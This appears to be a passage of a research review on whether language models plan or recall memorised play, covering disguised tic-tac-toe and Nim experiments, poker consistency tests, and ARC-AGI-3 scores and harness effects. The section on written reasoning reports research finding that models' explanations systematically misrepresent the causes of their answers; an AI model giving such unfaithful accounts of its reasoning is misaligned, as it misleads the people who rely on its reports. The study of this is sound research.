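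Pleiss and colleagues define memorization as accurate performance on the kind of material a model trained on. They don't observe whether the model recalls anything, so if GPT-5 calculated its moves in every common opening, its low loss would still count as memorization.

### Tic-tac-toe as a game of sums

A researcher can avoid the problem of difficulty by changing how a game looks without changing the game itself. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) wrote new rules for tic-tac-toe that kept its game tree, so every position in the disguised game corresponds to one in the original, with the same choices and results.

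In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be claimed once. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a magic square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. So claiming a number is the same as marking its square.

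Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 7. The first player then takes 2 and threatens to take 8, since 2 + 5 + 8 = 15, so the second player has to take 8. Now the first player takes 4, which threatens both 6 (4 + 5 + 6) and 9 (2 + 4 + 9), and the second player can take only one of them. On the board, the first player holds the center and two corners, with an open diagonal and an open column. Finding this trap by working out the consequences requires looking three half-moves ahead in either version, but a player who had memorized it as a picture might not find it in a list of numbers.

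Rada and Lisý also used one milder disguise and two stronger ones. The milder one drops the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W. One of the stronger ones adds 5 to every number and raises the winning sum to 30. The other is a story in which players cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and each jump length from 1 to 9 can be claimed only once.

Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, mostly with high reasoning effort. Rada and Lisý counted how often each model chose an optimal move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also searched summaries of the models' reasoning for the name of the original game. The table shows results for six of the models and gives, in brackets, the share of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

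| Model | Original | B and W | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 87.1% (83.0%) | 88.8% (93.1%) | 78.5% (42.4%) | 84.4% (48.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 95.0% (99.8%) | 99.1% (92.2%) | 99.1% (25.6%) | 70.3% (18.9%) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9% | 95.6% (100%) | 100% (99.6%) | 98.6% (63.3%) | 72.1% (43.5%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 98.2% (42.2%) | 100% (91.0%) | 93.7% (27.7%) | 95.9% (76.4%) |
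| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 97.1% (49.4%) | 100% (58.0%) | 99.5% (43.5%) | 99.1% (71.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% (97.6%) | 100% (99.3%) | 100% (82.7%) | 100% (97.8%) |

Most disguises made little difference. Across nine models and four disguises, the share of good moves fell by more than four percentage points in only five of the 36 cases. In the sum-to-15 version, every model did at least as well as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models had encountered this well-known puzzle before. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than finding a diagonal in a board written as text.

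Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 were exceptions. Each lost more than 20 points on the river story, far too much to be chance. It's hard to attribute this to a failure to recognize the game, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries for the sum-to-30 version and still chose a good move 99.1% of the time. A model may also recognize a game without naming it, so the recognition figures are lower limits.

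Rada and Lisý conclude that the errors come mainly from poor reasoning at the time of decision rather than faulty recall. The stable results rule out reliance on moves memorized from pictures of the board. But a model could translate the new game into tic-tac-toe and then use what it remembers. Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a few rules cover almost all of it: complete a line if possible, otherwise block one, otherwise create two threats. The same rules work when the goal is to reach a sum instead of completing a line.

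This problem is worse in their disguised versions of Nim. In one, players dim light bulbs instead of removing counters. The models' play mostly stayed close to perfect, and they usually identified the game as Nim, which can be solved completely with an arithmetic rule and no look-ahead.

Connect Four is much too large to play well with a few rules, and the results were very different. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random player and lost all ten against a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. They made only about ten moves each before losing. Rada and Lisý didn't disguise this game, so the losses could come from weak planning, missing knowledge or trouble reading the board.

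### Whether the two results conflict

Pleiss and colleagues found that language models play chess much worse in unfamiliar positions, while Rada and Lisý found that unfamiliar descriptions of tic-tac-toe hardly affect play. Both can be true because the experiments changed different things. In the chess experiment, the rules and notation stayed the same, but the difficulty changed along with the positions. Changing the description of tic-tac-toe didn't make the game itself any harder or easier, and a model could still recognize it and recall how to play.

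Most of the chess results also come from models with little or no reasoning, while the tic-tac-toe models usually had high reasoning effort. In the chess result closest to Rada and Lisý's conditions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in 500 unfamiliar positions and lost less than a pawn per move on average. So the disagreement is mostly about random boards, where the chess experiment is hardest to interpret.

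Researchers could combine the designs by presenting both common and random chess positions in ordinary notation and in disguise, with new names for the pieces and squares. The disguise leaves the best move unchanged, so any drop in move quality must come from the new description. If a model played much worse with the disguise in common positions but hardly any worse in random ones, it was probably recalling openings. If its play worsened equally in both, it probably just had trouble reading the new notation.

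### The same action in every situation

The tests so far assume that a model's move depends on the position at all. In *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026), Kingston, Singh and Blair checked this in games of imperfect information, where players can't see everything that matters, such as the opponent's cards. Three small open models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning, played five games, including two simple forms of poker, against four opponents.

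Kingston and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by which player it was and which actions were legal. If the model chose the same action in every situation in a group, its choice did not depend on the situation. They ran the same check on an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. This is a sensible precaution because the right action is sometimes the same in every situation, as in their small version of the board game Hex.

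Of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, 46 gave the models enough different situations to test. In 38 of those, the equilibrium strategy's action varied with the situation. Among these 38, the model's action never varied with the situation in 10, varied in only some groups in 20, and varied in every group in 8.

An agent that gives the same answer to everything isn't planning, but it isn't relying much on memorized strategies either, since even a crude set of them would include playing a good poker card differently from a bad one. The test can therefore rule out planning but can't provide evidence for it.

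Its results also depend on the setup. The main runs used temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable output. When Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.2, which adds some randomness, the number of constant combinations fell from 16 to 5 of the 46. Some of that fall may come from the randomness itself, which can change an action even when the situation has no influence. The prompt's wording also mattered. With one prompt, the model OLMo's actions never depended on its card in the simpler poker game, while Mistral's mostly did. With an earlier prompt, the reverse was true. A finding of constant play therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and temperature, and these small models are weak evidence about the best ones.

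### What written reasoning can show

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the text can influence which move it chooses. A model that writes "if I take 4, I threaten both 6 and 9" has recorded part of a line of play and can then evaluate it. But it may already have chosen the move and be adding a justification. Kingston and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written explanations systematically misrepresented the causes of their answers.

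Pleiss and colleagues asked each model for its move and then a short justification. When a model followed this format, it wrote the justification too late to influence the move, so the justification is no evidence of how the model chose.

Kingston and colleagues compared models' stated beliefs with their actions. After each action, they used a separate prompt to ask the model what it believed the opponent was hiding, then checked whether the action was the best one given those beliefs. Depending on the model, 39% to 53% of actions were, compared with 36% to 38% expected from random actions. For at least one model, the stated beliefs were essentially unrelated to its play. However, the action and belief prompts described the opponent differently, which could explain part of the mismatch.

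Changing how much a model reasons is more informative than reading its reasoning, because it works like an ablation. In Rada and Lisý's tests on ordinary tic-tac-toe, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5 nano's share of good moves from 73.1% to 88.0% and GPT-5 mini's from 75.8% to 92.2%. In chess, going from minimal to moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in common positions, 85% in unfamiliar ones and 65% in random ones.

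Pleiss and colleagues interpret the chess result as a sign that reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has memorized. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per common position, 11,800 per unfamiliar one and 17,000 per random one. Its improvement per thousand tokens was 22.5% in common positions and 3.8% in random ones. But the total improvement can't exceed 100%, so the improvement per token will nearly always be low when the model writes many tokens. A model that plans would also think longer about positions it doesn't recognize. And the largest improvement came in the unfamiliar positions, none of which is in the database, which seems to count against the idea that reasoning mainly helps with recall.

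Even so, a gain from more reasoning doesn't show how much of that reasoning was reading, recalling or calculating. Disguising tic-tac-toe as the river story raised GPT-5.4's output from about 800 to 3,600 tokens per move, although the game was no deeper. Much of the extra text presumably went into understanding the rules.

A better test would edit the model's reasoning, as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban network's plans. A researcher could stop a model just before it moves, change one predicted consequence in its text, and let it continue. In the number game, the altered line might say that 6 and 9 are taken. If the model avoids 4, its choice depended on that prediction. If it takes 4 anyway, it either noticed the mistake or wasn't relying on the text. Repeating the test with an equally false but irrelevant line would help distinguish these two explanations. Outside researchers often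 can't do this with commercial models. Rada and Lisý, for instance, had only summaries of the reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the models of late 2026

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests language models on games they are unlikely to have read about. Each is a small puzzle on a 64×64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned in harder levels. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public and 110 are hidden, with 55 of the hidden games for official tests and 55 for a competition.

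The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. If a person needs h actions to finish a level for the first time and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit of 1.15, and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. An agent that matches the person on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 25%. The score counts only actions in the game, not thinking, so an agent does better by working out consequences beforehand than by trying things to see what happens.

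ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on 25 March 2026. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the two for GPT-6 Astra come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
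| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The benchmark went from nearly impossible for AI to solved in less than eight months. Smaller models still do badly. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on 7 October, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on 5 November. In the competition, where programs have to run offline, the winning entry scored 72.56%, according to results released on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

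The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved when it could keep its reasoning between steps (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes that model's official score of 7.8% to a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 also used a provider adapter when it scored 100%, so that score isn't comparable with the 7.8%.

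Removing a model's memory of what it has learned about the rules will hurt it however well it plans, so the low scores in July were poor evidence that language models can't plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (November 2026) describes a system that scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. If the subtitle is right, some of the failures came from not making sense of the grid.

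High scores are better evidence, because a player has to explore, model the game, find the goal and plan well enough to finish. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions. Since the official games are hidden, the model can't simply have read the solutions. We'd expect planning to produce few actions and an explicit set of rules, but nobody has yet shown that changing those rules changes the model's moves.

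Extended reasoning seems to have added little once the model could keep its history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Astra could still have planned by looking ahead within its forward passes or in the ordinary text of its answers, so turning off the reasoning setting isn't a reliable way to remove planning from such a model.

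Models may also have learned conventions shared by games of the same genre. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move. It did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although the test can't identify what Anthropic trained the model on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

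If Opus 5 stated the rules before its first move, it must have guessed them from how the game looked rather than discovered them by playing. It could still have used those rules to plan its moves. A score that counts only actions rewards both retrieving the rules and planning with them.
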